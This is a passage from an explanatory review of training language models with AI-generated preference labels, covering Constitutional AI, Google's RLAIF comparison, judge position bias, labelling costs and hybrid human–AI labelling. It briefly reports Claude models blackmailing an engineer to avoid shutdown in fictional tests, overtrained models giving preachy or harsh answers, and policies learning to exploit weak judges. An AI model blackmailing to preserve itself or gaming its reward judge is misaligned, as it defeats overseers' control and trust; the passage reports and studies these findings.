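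They ran this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 pairs of instructions at random each time. Many of the pairs are about harm in general, while others are specifically about sexism, crime or suitability for children. The random draw could produce odd results. In one chain, which began with a question about stealing from a grocery store, the model wrote in its second critique that the revised answer was perfect, and in its fourth that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children.

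Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Even so, the first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. Asking for a revision without a critique gave worse results for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. They kept the critiques because these might reveal some of the model's reasoning, which is a weak argument if the critiques are often wrong.

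The researchers then trained a model that had only learned to continue text to imitate the revised answers, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. The trained model was still more harmful than the earlier assistant, but the main purpose of this training was to give the second stage a better starting point. Reinforcement learning can only make an answer more likely if the model sometimes produces it, so a model that never declines with an explanation can't be rewarded for doing so. The researchers used 16 pairs of instructions for the same reason. Using more pairs made the revisions more varied, though it did not improve their harmlessness scores.

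### From the judge's probabilities to a soft label

The second stage is RLHF with an AI judge labelling harmlessness. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each red-team prompt. The judge receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". The researchers then read off the probabilities that it would continue with A or with B. They draw the principle for each pair at random from a set of 16 specific to this stage. The resulting reward model was noticeably more robust than one trained on labels from a single principle.

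In the wifi example, answer A explains that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and suggests asking for a guest password. Answer B is "I can't answer that." The judge is asked which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it gives A a probability of 0.42 and B 0.18, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other words. Dividing both by their sum, 0.60, gives a soft label of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

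To train a reward model on the soft label, one weights the two possible outcomes in the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −0.7 log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − 0.3 log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

The loss is smallest when the reward model also predicts a 0.70 chance for A, which happens at a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the reward model scores A two points above B, it predicts 0.88, and training on this pair will bring the scores closer together. A hard label for A would push them further apart, however wide the gap already was.

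Soft labels therefore record how close the judge's decision was, which a rater's single click does not. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. They suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that an answer it gave 70% was the better one about 70% of the time. They had checked the calibration on their own test questions.

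The researchers also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. This had made large models more accurate on the test questions, but it pushed the judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1. Once the judge has written an argument that A is better, it is almost certain to pick A, even if it might have argued for B on another attempt. If the probability for A is 0.98, the reward model's target gap is log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, more than four times the gap for the 0.70 label. Models trained on such labels learned to give more extreme answers.

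As a crude remedy, the researchers clamped the probabilities, raising any below 0.40 to 0.40 and lowering any above 0.60 to 0.60. The target gap for the 0.98 label then drops to 0.41. Clamping between 0.20 and 0.80 had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. But since the reasoning pushes nearly every probability to one extreme or the other, nearly every clamped label must come out as 60 to 40, and the information about which decisions were close is lost. Running the reasoning several times and averaging the probabilities would preserve some of it, but would take several times the computation. On the test questions, averaging five runs improved accuracy slightly further.

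Anthropic had 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness, one for each red-team prompt, and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so about 43% of the labels came from people. It trained a single reward model on both sets and used that model to train the policy.

### The crowdworkers' verdict

Crowdworkers tested the models by holding conversations in which two models answered at every turn, and picking the better answer each time. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than the assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Step-by-step reasoning made them slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. They were almost never evasive. The new model answered the question about careers for women by saying that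 one of the best paths is any career a woman is passionate about, and it named fields from engineering to law.

However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones, because Anthropic changed its instructions for judging harmlessness. When it collected the human labels, it asked only for the more harmless answer. For the final tests, it told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older assistant was therefore tested on a different standard from the one it was trained on, whereas the new method aimed to avoid evasive answers from the start. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the change probably lowered the older assistant's score. New human labels collected under the later instructions might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers did not collect any. Google later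 compared AI and human labels more directly.

Another measurement does not depend on the new instructions. In earlier work, red teamers had rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they got a model to produce something harmful, and Anthropic had trained a language model to predict these ratings. On 64 hand-picked prompts, the predicted harm fell steadily during training for both the older assistant and the models trained with AI labels. AI labels can clearly teach a model to be harmless, but the evidence that they do so better than human labels is weaker.

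Overoptimisation occurred here too. Models trained for too long became harsh with users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. When one user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model answered with a firm no, then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen. A judge choosing the more caring of two answers would seldom penalise such reassurance, so training did little to discourage it.

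The researchers responded by rewriting the principles, and three of the 16 now steer the judge away from answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. The method is most convenient here, because they could change a sentence and have the judge label everything again. Their impression from reading the answers was that they had improved, but some still had the same problem. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", a model in the paper's published samples called the stereotypes behind the question incredibly offensive and suggested therapy if the user struggled with these issues.

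### Where people still judge

People shaped the process in more ways than by writing principles. Bai and colleagues write in their summary that the list of principles is the only human oversight, which is true at most of harmlessness and overstated even there. People wrote the 42,496 human prompts while trying to bait a model. The 135,296 human comparisons went into the new reward model, and labels of the same kind had trained the helpful model that wrote and revised the answers in the first stage. The researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples for the judge. They also read the outputs, decided that some were preachy, and chose how tightly to clamp the probabilities. Crowdworkers then decided whether the procedure had succeeded.

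Bai and colleagues say in the Constitutional AI paper that their long-term goal is to make human supervision more effective, not to abolish it. They also admit that they picked the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and say that a larger group of stakeholders should rework them.

Constitutional AI replaced the many small decisions about harm that crowdworkers made in the older method with a small number of decisions by a few researchers, which applied to every pair. This gives those researchers a good deal of influence. Anthropic replies that nobody can build a general AI system without choosing some principles for it, even if they remain hidden or implicit. Its own principles are at least short and public, so outsiders can read them and object.

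The reply is partly right, but the principles leave most of the decision to the judge. One of them asks for the answer that sounds most like what a peaceful, ethical and wise person such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. Two people could accept that principle and still choose different answers to the wifi request. A language model made 182,831 such choices using whatever notion of wisdom it had learned from its training text, and nobody can read those labels as a statement of values either. But researchers can change one principle, run the judge again and see which labels change, which would be slow and expensive with human raters. They can also leave the judge less discretion by having it mark answers against a list of specific criteria, as some developers now do.

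Raters see a model's harmful answers when they label them. Bai and colleagues also warn that if developers need fewer raters, they may release models that people have not thoroughly tested and observed, with faults that no one foresaw.

### What Anthropic discloses about current models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a very different constitution, more than 80 pages long. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favors cultivating good judgment over strict rules, and explains its reasons at length. Its credited authors include "several Claude models". In the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it dropped its list of standalone principles because a model needs to understand the reasons behind them to act well in unfamiliar situations.

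The announcement also confirms that Anthropic still uses AI feedback. Claude uses the constitution to generate training conversations, answers that fit its values and "rankings of possible responses", and Anthropic can train later Claude models on all of these. Speaking only for himself in a March 2026 talk, Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, described creating and grading training data as a more important use of such documents than giving them to a model as instructions (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

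In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the remedies, which was to train on conversations where a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude wrote and improved the user's question and drafted an answer. It then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. This last step, which closely resembles the revisions of 2022, produced most of the benefit. A model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% for one trained on the unrevised drafts.

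People still had to choose which model would do this work. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the more capable Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

Kutasov and colleagues also say that Anthropic still uses a preference model, its name for a reward model, in RLHF. They used this model's scores to select examples of good behaviour for training. This worked less well than selection by a prompted AI judge, which had only lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They believe that the preference model of the time, like Claude, was poor at judging what was appropriate in these scenarios. A judge that shares the policy's blind spots cannot correct them, wherever its labels come from. The researchers say that alignment still requires, among other things, a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution. Anthropic has used the methods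 they describe on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

The system cards, long reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, cover testing in much more detail than training. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the sections on training data and process, crowd workers, and Anthropic's usage policy all start on the same page. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card for Anthropic's newest models, discusses the training section under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

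For the 2022 experiments, Anthropic published every principle, the format of the judge's prompt and the number of labels from each source. In its 2026 announcement, it does not say what share of the current preference labels comes from Claude rather than people, how Claude uses an 80-page document to rank particular answers, or how often anyone checks those rankings.

These gaps matter more than they would have in 2022 because the constitution, though still public, is no longer short and leaves more to interpretation. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique from outside Anthropic, argues that much depends on how the document is used in training, since much of it is deliberately hedged and vague. The critique calls for at least an overview of that process, like the one Anthropic published with its 2023 constitution, and says this is unlikely to give away any trade secrets.

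## Google's test of AI labels against human labels

Anthropic's experiment could not show whether AI labels are as good as human ones, because the instructions for judging harmlessness changed along with the source of the labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had a language model label pairs of answers that people had already labelled. They then trained one policy on each set of labels and asked people which policy wrote better answers. The paper's models are old, since a first version came out in 2023, but Liu, Shi and Sun still cite it in their 2026 survey as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue.

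### Same pairs, different labels

Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. For helpful and harmless dialogue, they used Anthropic's human comparisons, with more than 40,000 training pairs for each. They built the policies from the Extra-Small version of PaLM 2, Google's main family of language models in 2023. For summarisation, they first trained it to imitate summaries written by Reddit users. For dialogue, they used a version that Google had already trained to follow instructions. These starting models are the baselines. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model.

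The AI labels depended on some human ones, because the researchers chose the wording of the judge's prompt by testing which version agreed best with human labels, using 3,000 to 4,000 labelled pairs per task. They also saved several versions of each policy during training, including the policy trained on human labels, and chose between them partly by asking a language model. Neither step obviously favours human or AI labels.

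For the final test, raters ranked several policies' answers to the same prompt, without ties. Three raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers. For harmless dialogue, they instead marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank.

### How the judge labelled a pair

The judge's prompt contained an introduction, sometimes one or more worked examples, the Reddit post with its two summaries, and the words "Preferred Summary=". The judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" gave a soft label, as in Anthropic's method. A short version of the introduction only asked which summary was better, while a detailed version defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human raters do.

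In an optional reasoning step, the judge first explained which summary was better. The researchers then added this explanation to the prompt and asked for the verdict. The explanations could be wrong. In one post, a man was insecure because his girlfriend had not yet started college. The judge rejected a summary for saying that she had graduated, but the summary had mentioned her "lack of college graduation".

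With the short introduction alone, the judge agreed with the human label on 76.1% of summary pairs, 67.8% of helpfulness pairs and 69.4% of harmlessness pairs. The best prompt for each task raised these rates to 78.0%, 69.1% and 72.1%. Reasoning helped with summaries and usually with helpfulness. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Sampling 16 varied explanations and averaging the resulting verdicts also lowered agreement, whereas Anthropic had found a slight benefit from averaging five.

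The size of the judge mattered much more than the wording of the prompt. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with people 78.0% of the time, Small 73.8% and Extra-Small 62.7%.

Lee and colleagues measured the AI judge's 78% agreement with human raters only on summary pairs where the rater had been highly confident. They point out that 78% compares well with the 73 to 77% agreement that OpenAI had estimated among people, but the comparison favors the judge because people would probably also agree with each other more often on those pairs.

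### Position bias and its correction

AI judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, for 18% of pairs. The rate was 21% for Small and 56% for Extra-Small. A judge that chose at random would do this half the time, without favouring either position. When Extra-Small chose the same position twice, it chose the second 99% of the time, while Large chose the first in 94% of such cases.

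The researchers corrected for this by asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. To see why this works, let d be how strongly the judge really prefers A, and b the push it gives to whichever answer comes first. Under the same sigmoid formula that turns reward scores into probabilities,

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(d + b) when A comes first

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(d − b) when A comes second

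The average of the two probabilities is above 0.5 exactly when d is above 0, however large b is, so the answer the judge likes better still gets the higher average. But the label becomes weaker as b grows. If d is 0.5, an unbiased judge would give A a probability of 0.62. With b at 1, the two orders give 0.82 and 0.38, which average 0.60. With b at 3, the average is only 0.52. The correction also assumes the push is the same in both orders, which may not be true of a real judge.

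Some newer judges still have this problem. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed each of four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, without allowing ties. The share of pairs for which a judge chose the same position both times ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). In *BayesJudge* (2026), another test on summaries, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely favoured either position, but Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second.

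Other studies found less position bias in some models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the share of wins for each answer position was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B, and it was generally smallest for the strongest models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges.

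The studies disagree partly because of what they count. A judge that guesses on close pairs will often choose the same position in both orders, even if it leans towards neither position overall. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges compare texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students to understand, and found that most of the inconsistency was on close pairs. Asking in both orders is still a sensible precaution, though it doubles the number of calls to the judge.

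### What people preferred

Policies trained with AI labels were about as good as those trained with human labels for summaries and helpful dialogue, and better for harmlessness. The table gives the raters' judgments and an estimate of what they would have been if the answers had been equally long.

| Comparison | Raters' verdict | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
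| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

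The length correction matters most for summaries. Both trained policies wrote summaries averaging about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicted the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. This removed more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline. The method is rough because a longer summary may win by including more of the post. The two policies' summaries were almost the same length, so the correction hardly affects the comparison between human and AI labels.

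The tie is surprising because the reward model trained on human labels predicted human verdicts better than the one trained on AI labels. It was right on 79.3% of held-out summary pairs, against 74.2%, and on 76.0% of helpfulness pairs, against 67.8%. A further experiment suggests that this kind of accuracy does not predict well how good a policy will be. The researchers trained two summary policies on AI labels, one from the short prompt and one from the detailed prompt with reasoning. The detailed prompt led to the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%), but raters preferred its policy 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. This was one pair of training runs, so the result could be due to chance.

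The harmlessness result needs more caution. The raters did not assess whether these answers were useful, so evasive answers could score well. The AI labels may also have been more consistent than the human labels. The reward model trained on human labels had its lowest accuracy on harmlessness, at 72.1%, which suggests those labels were harder to learn from. The judge's task was also narrow, because its prompt covered only which answer was more harmful.

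Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF policy's summaries sometimes made up plausible details, such as an age that the post did not mention. They also noticed that the RLAIF policy wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post had not asked that. However, when raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the two policies' scores did not differ significantly. Both policies also learned to add stray full stops and spaces at the end of summaries, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to raters.

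The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement over the baseline after correcting for length. Their main result therefore covers three tasks on which human labels were already known to work.

### Scoring answers without a reward model

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, since its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. In direct RLAIF, the judge scores each new answer during training, and that score is the reward. The judge's prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers take the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

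score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. The researchers then rescale it to lie between −1 and 1.

The researchers used the Extra-Small model as the judge to limit compute, since it has to process every answer the policy generates. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those from a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels 60% of the time. With the correction for length, these figures fall to 65% and 56%. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to using the judge directly, but they also had it score summaries instead of comparing them, which may account for some of the gain.

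These experiments also tested a judge no larger than the policy. With Extra-Small's labels and an ordinary reward model, raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% with Large's labels. After correcting for length, both rates were 59%. This is a good result for a judge that agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Averaging over both orders of each pair kept the judge's position bias from deciding the labels, and its random errors partly cancelled out.

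For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Raters still preferred direct RLAIF's answers to the baseline's 66% of the time, before any correction for length. A model can apparently recognise better answers than the ones it usually writes, and training makes it write them more often.

The danger is overoptimisation, in which a policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes because they are rewarded. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on open-ended tasks against small judges with 1.7 billion parameters and used a much larger model to check the results. When the small judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the scores it gave rose steadily while the larger model's scores eventually dropped very low. Judges that reasoned first led to better policies, and the larger model's scores still declined,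 but less. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within one family of models, policies learned to exploit weaker judges faster.

A judge need not be better at a task than the model it helps train. In *RLSR* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 42% of a set of hard integration problems, but training with it as the judge raised another model's success rate from 50% to 67%. Integrals are a favourable case because differentiating an answer to check it is easier than finding it, and open-ended tasks have no comparable check.

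### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06, using prices from September 2023. For the human label, they assumed that a rater reads the post and both summaries, 304 words on average. Google Cloud's labelling service charged between $90 and $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about 11 cents per unit, which gives

304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

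For the AI label, they used the price of OpenAI's GPT-4, although PaLM 2 had done the actual labelling. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. The prompt had 830 tokens, the explanation 61, and the judge saw each pair in both orders:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

A human label cost about 12 times as much as an AI label. Labeling 100,000 comparisons would cost $67,000 with people and about $6,000 with the AI judge.

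Both figures are probably too low. Because of the reasoning step, the judge has to read the prompt twice before giving its verdict, but the estimate counts only one reading. If the provider charged in full for both, the AI label would cost about 11 cents and the ratio would fall to six. The human estimate leaves out the cost of hiring and training raters. It also assumes a quick reading, without the extra steps that OpenAI required of its raters.

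Model prices have changed since 2023 and differ greatly between models, so the current cost of an AI label depends on which judge a developer uses. Suppose a judge costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. With Lee and colleagues' token counts, a label would cost less than half a cent, and the human label would cost almost 150 times as much. But judges now often reason at length. If this one wrote 1,000 tokens before each verdict, its label would cost 2.3 cents, and the human label would cost 29 times as much.

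The ratio grows much larger when the human is a specialist. If a doctor charges $150 an hour and needs ten minutes to compare two long answers about a patient's treatment, the label costs $25. If the judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each order of the answers, its label costs about 5 cents at the same assumed prices, roughly one five-hundredth as much. Developers also have the most reason to doubt the judge in these cases. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

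*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's verdicts on answers to 271,000 prompts for the open model Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, or a little under 4 cents per prompt. The typical small contract for human labels that Lambert describes costs 50 times as much in total.

### Copying the judge's answers instead

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether a strong model is better used to write training answers or to judge answers. Many open models of the time had first learned by imitating answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step improved the models greatly, and developers credited the AI feedback. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the feedback was mostly making up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers in the first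 step.

They tested this on about 46,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, using several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They trained some models to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, and others to imitate GPT-4's. In the feedback version, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preference labels on the other 90% through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Imitating answers to more prompts brought little further benefit, so the small share used for imitation did not put this version at a disadvantage. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

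GPT-4's preference labels typically raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5, although Llama 7B gained much less. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model. When models started by imitating GPT-4, adding its labels brought little or no gain. The same pattern appeared with Claude in place of GPT-4.

The published figures are most precise for Mistral 7B. AI feedback with DPO added 14.4 points to the model that had imitated GPT-3.5 on a tenth of the prompts. AI feedback with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning added at most 3.4 points. Sharma and colleagues think their limited computing budget may explain this smaller gain. Imitating GPT-4 added roughly 20 points or more.

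Their explanation is that labellers can only choose among the answers they are shown. Under the standard training objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 150. That makes a big difference to an answer the starting model gives once in a hundred attempts, but an answer it gives once in a billion stays rare and will probably never appear among the labelled pairs. Imitation can teach the model that rarer answer directly.

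Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The weak model's answers mostly ranked around the 40th percentile, and the strong model's around the 80th. Training the weak model on 500,000 error-free preference labels still left it worse than imitating the strong model would have. In their real experiments, they made the task easier for AI feedback by including one GPT-3.5 answer in each pair.

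A weakness of the study is that GPT-4 wrote the model answers, labelled the pairs and assessed the results, with no human raters checking the outcome. Sharma and colleagues argue that this should favour training on feedback, because the model learns the same preferences used in the final test. But GPT-4 may also rate answers that resemble its own more highly, which would favour imitation.

They also caution against applying the finding to human feedback, because a crowdworker who prefers long, detailed answers may not take the trouble to write them. A language model can easily write such answers, and having it write one can even be cheaper than having it read and compare two.

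### What remains of Google's result

Sharma and colleagues' criticism affects how to interpret the lead that Google's two policies had over their baseline, but not the tie between human and AI labels, because both policies started from that same baseline. The summary baseline had learned from ordinary Reddit users, while the judge was a much larger model that could probably have written better summaries. Training the small model on summaries from the judge might have improved it as much or more, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

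The helpful dialogue result is the hardest to explain as imitation of a stronger model, because the judge and the starting policy were the same model and the judge's feedback still improved the policy.

Later experiments fit this division. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a model that invents its own tasks, answers them and grades the answers. Using a stronger model only for the grading made little difference. Imitating the stronger model's best answers worked slightly better than the original method.

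Geng and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which every available answer is worse than what the model can already write. They took a public set of preference pairs and kept only answers from models weaker than the one they were training, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight standard tests from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO to train it to prefer those answers to the rejected ones raised the score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

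They then applied the idea to Tülu 3's training, without GPT-4o's verdicts. For each prompt, they took one answer from a model with 3 billion parameters and one from a model with 1.5 billion, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. The label was sometimes wrong, and neither small model was stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model being trained. The trained model still matched Tülu 3's average on 11 tests. Most of these tests measure things like mathematics and factual knowledge, so they provide less evidence about open-ended writing, but the finding raises doubts about how much a careful AI judge had contributed.

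A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that a model can learn from pairs of poor answers, but can also take the preference too far. The researchers rewarded a model for the number of bold section headings in its answers, which initially averaged 5.9. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. The model had learned from the labels that more headings were better, but the labels didn't indicate how many would be too many.

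## Splitting the labelling between people and AI

Google had people and an AI judge label the same pairs to compare their labels. A developer on a budget has little reason to buy both labels for every pair. It can pay people to label some pairs and use an AI judge for the rest at a small fraction of the price, but it first has to work out which pairs are worth paying a person to label.

### Predicting which pairs need a person

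*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a system built by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, to decide whether a person or an AI should label each pair of answers. The researchers first collected MultiPref, a dataset of just over 10,000 pairs. The prompts came from public collections, mostly of real users' requests. Crowdworkers hired through Prolific compared the answers, and GPT-4 labelled the same pairs. The researchers could then assemble any mixture of the two, using the human label for some pairs and GPT-4's for the others.

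They trained reward models on such mixtures and scored each one on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. They described each mixture by counting the human-labelled pairs with particular features, such as a long prompt or two similar answers. They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the RewardBench score from these counts. With it, they can estimate the scores of new mixtures without training a reward model on each, and they choose the mixture with the highest estimate.

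With the squared terms, the predicted score can be highest when people label only some of the pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is 70 + 4n − n², where n is the number of pairs of a certain kind, in thousands, that go to people. The score peaks at 74 when n is 2. Beyond 2,000 pairs, replacing more AI labels with human ones lowers the predicted score.

On MultiPref, a mix of human and AI labels, about 37% of them human, produced a better reward model than human labels alone, and three other datasets showed a similar pattern. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made a moderate number of demands. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI judge.

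The researchers used RewardBench both to choose the mixture and to measure its success, so they may partly have learned what RewardBench favours. A high RewardBench score is also weaker evidence than it once was. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on newer tests.

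### A small checked set that guides millions of labels

Liu and colleagues work at Skywork AI, a Chinese company that released its second series of reward models in July 2025. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. The pairs already had labels, mostly from AI models, and the team had to work out which ones to trust. In an early experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their reward model.

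Fewer than 20 annotators, some of them the researchers themselves, checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. At that pace they would have produced around 100,000 labels, which the researchers call "gold". An AI model first wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what to look for in a good answer, and the annotators then corrected them. The annotators could also search the web and consult AI models, but had to make the final decision themselves.

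The researchers then trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the gold pairs. For each gold pair it got wrong, they fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each one it got right, they fetched 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p was the probability the model gave to the correct choice. A probability of 0.6 therefore brought in four new pairs, and 0.95 brought in one. Several AI judges saw similar gold pairs as worked examples, then labelled the new pairs and pooled their verdicts. Eight rounds of this covered up to a million pairs.

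No people were involved in selecting from the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The researchers trained a second reward model on gold labels only. They kept a pair if its original label matched the preference of this model and of either the AI judges or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. This process selected most of the final 26 million pairs. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the process had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

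To compare ways of labelling, Liu and colleagues relabelled the gold pairs by four methods and measured how often each matched the gold label.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

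The comparison puts people without tools at a disadvantage because the gold labels came from annotators who had AI tools and AI-drafted guidelines. Any different verdict from an unaided person counted as an error. The 93% shows that the full method reproduces Skywork's own procedure well, but not that the method is right 93% of the time, especially on subjective pairs.

The reward models' benchmark scores are better evidence. The main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. An experiment on an earlier set of 16 million pairs shows how much the human labels contributed. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on unchecked pairs averaged 72.2. Filtering the pairs with AI judges and a reward model, but no human guidance, raised this to 74.2. Filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0,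 and also reversing the labels that the process had rejected raised it to 83.0.

People contributed much less when they worked without help. In a test on the first round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model's average by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written notes, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI models as well. AI judges working alone had added 0.1 points in a similar test. Most of the benefit therefore came from people and AI models working on the same pair, which doesn't happen in a system that sends each pair to one or the other.

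Skywork's annotators concentrated on objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded a pair if they could not decide which answer was better. The AI models rated about three-quarters of the collection as objective, and much of it concerned facts or code. The method's success is therefore weaker evidence that it would work for tasks such as writing condolence letters, where two careful people may prefer different answers.

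### Can an AI judge take a rater's place?

Training a reward model to find out whether an AI judge's labels are good enough takes a lot of resources. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a less demanding check, which needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the AI judge and the omitted rater agree with the others.

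Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each choose the better letter in 100 pairs, and the AI judge does the same. Leave out Carla. On 80 pairs she and the judge do equally well, either because they chose the same letter or because Ana and Ben disagreed with each other. On 12 pairs the judge sides with Ana and Ben and Carla does not, and on 8 it is the other way round. The judge does at least as well as Carla on 92% of pairs, and she does at least as well as the judge on 88%. The judge beats Carla if

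judge's share > Carla's share − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε (epsilon) reflects the lower cost and effort of using AI. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

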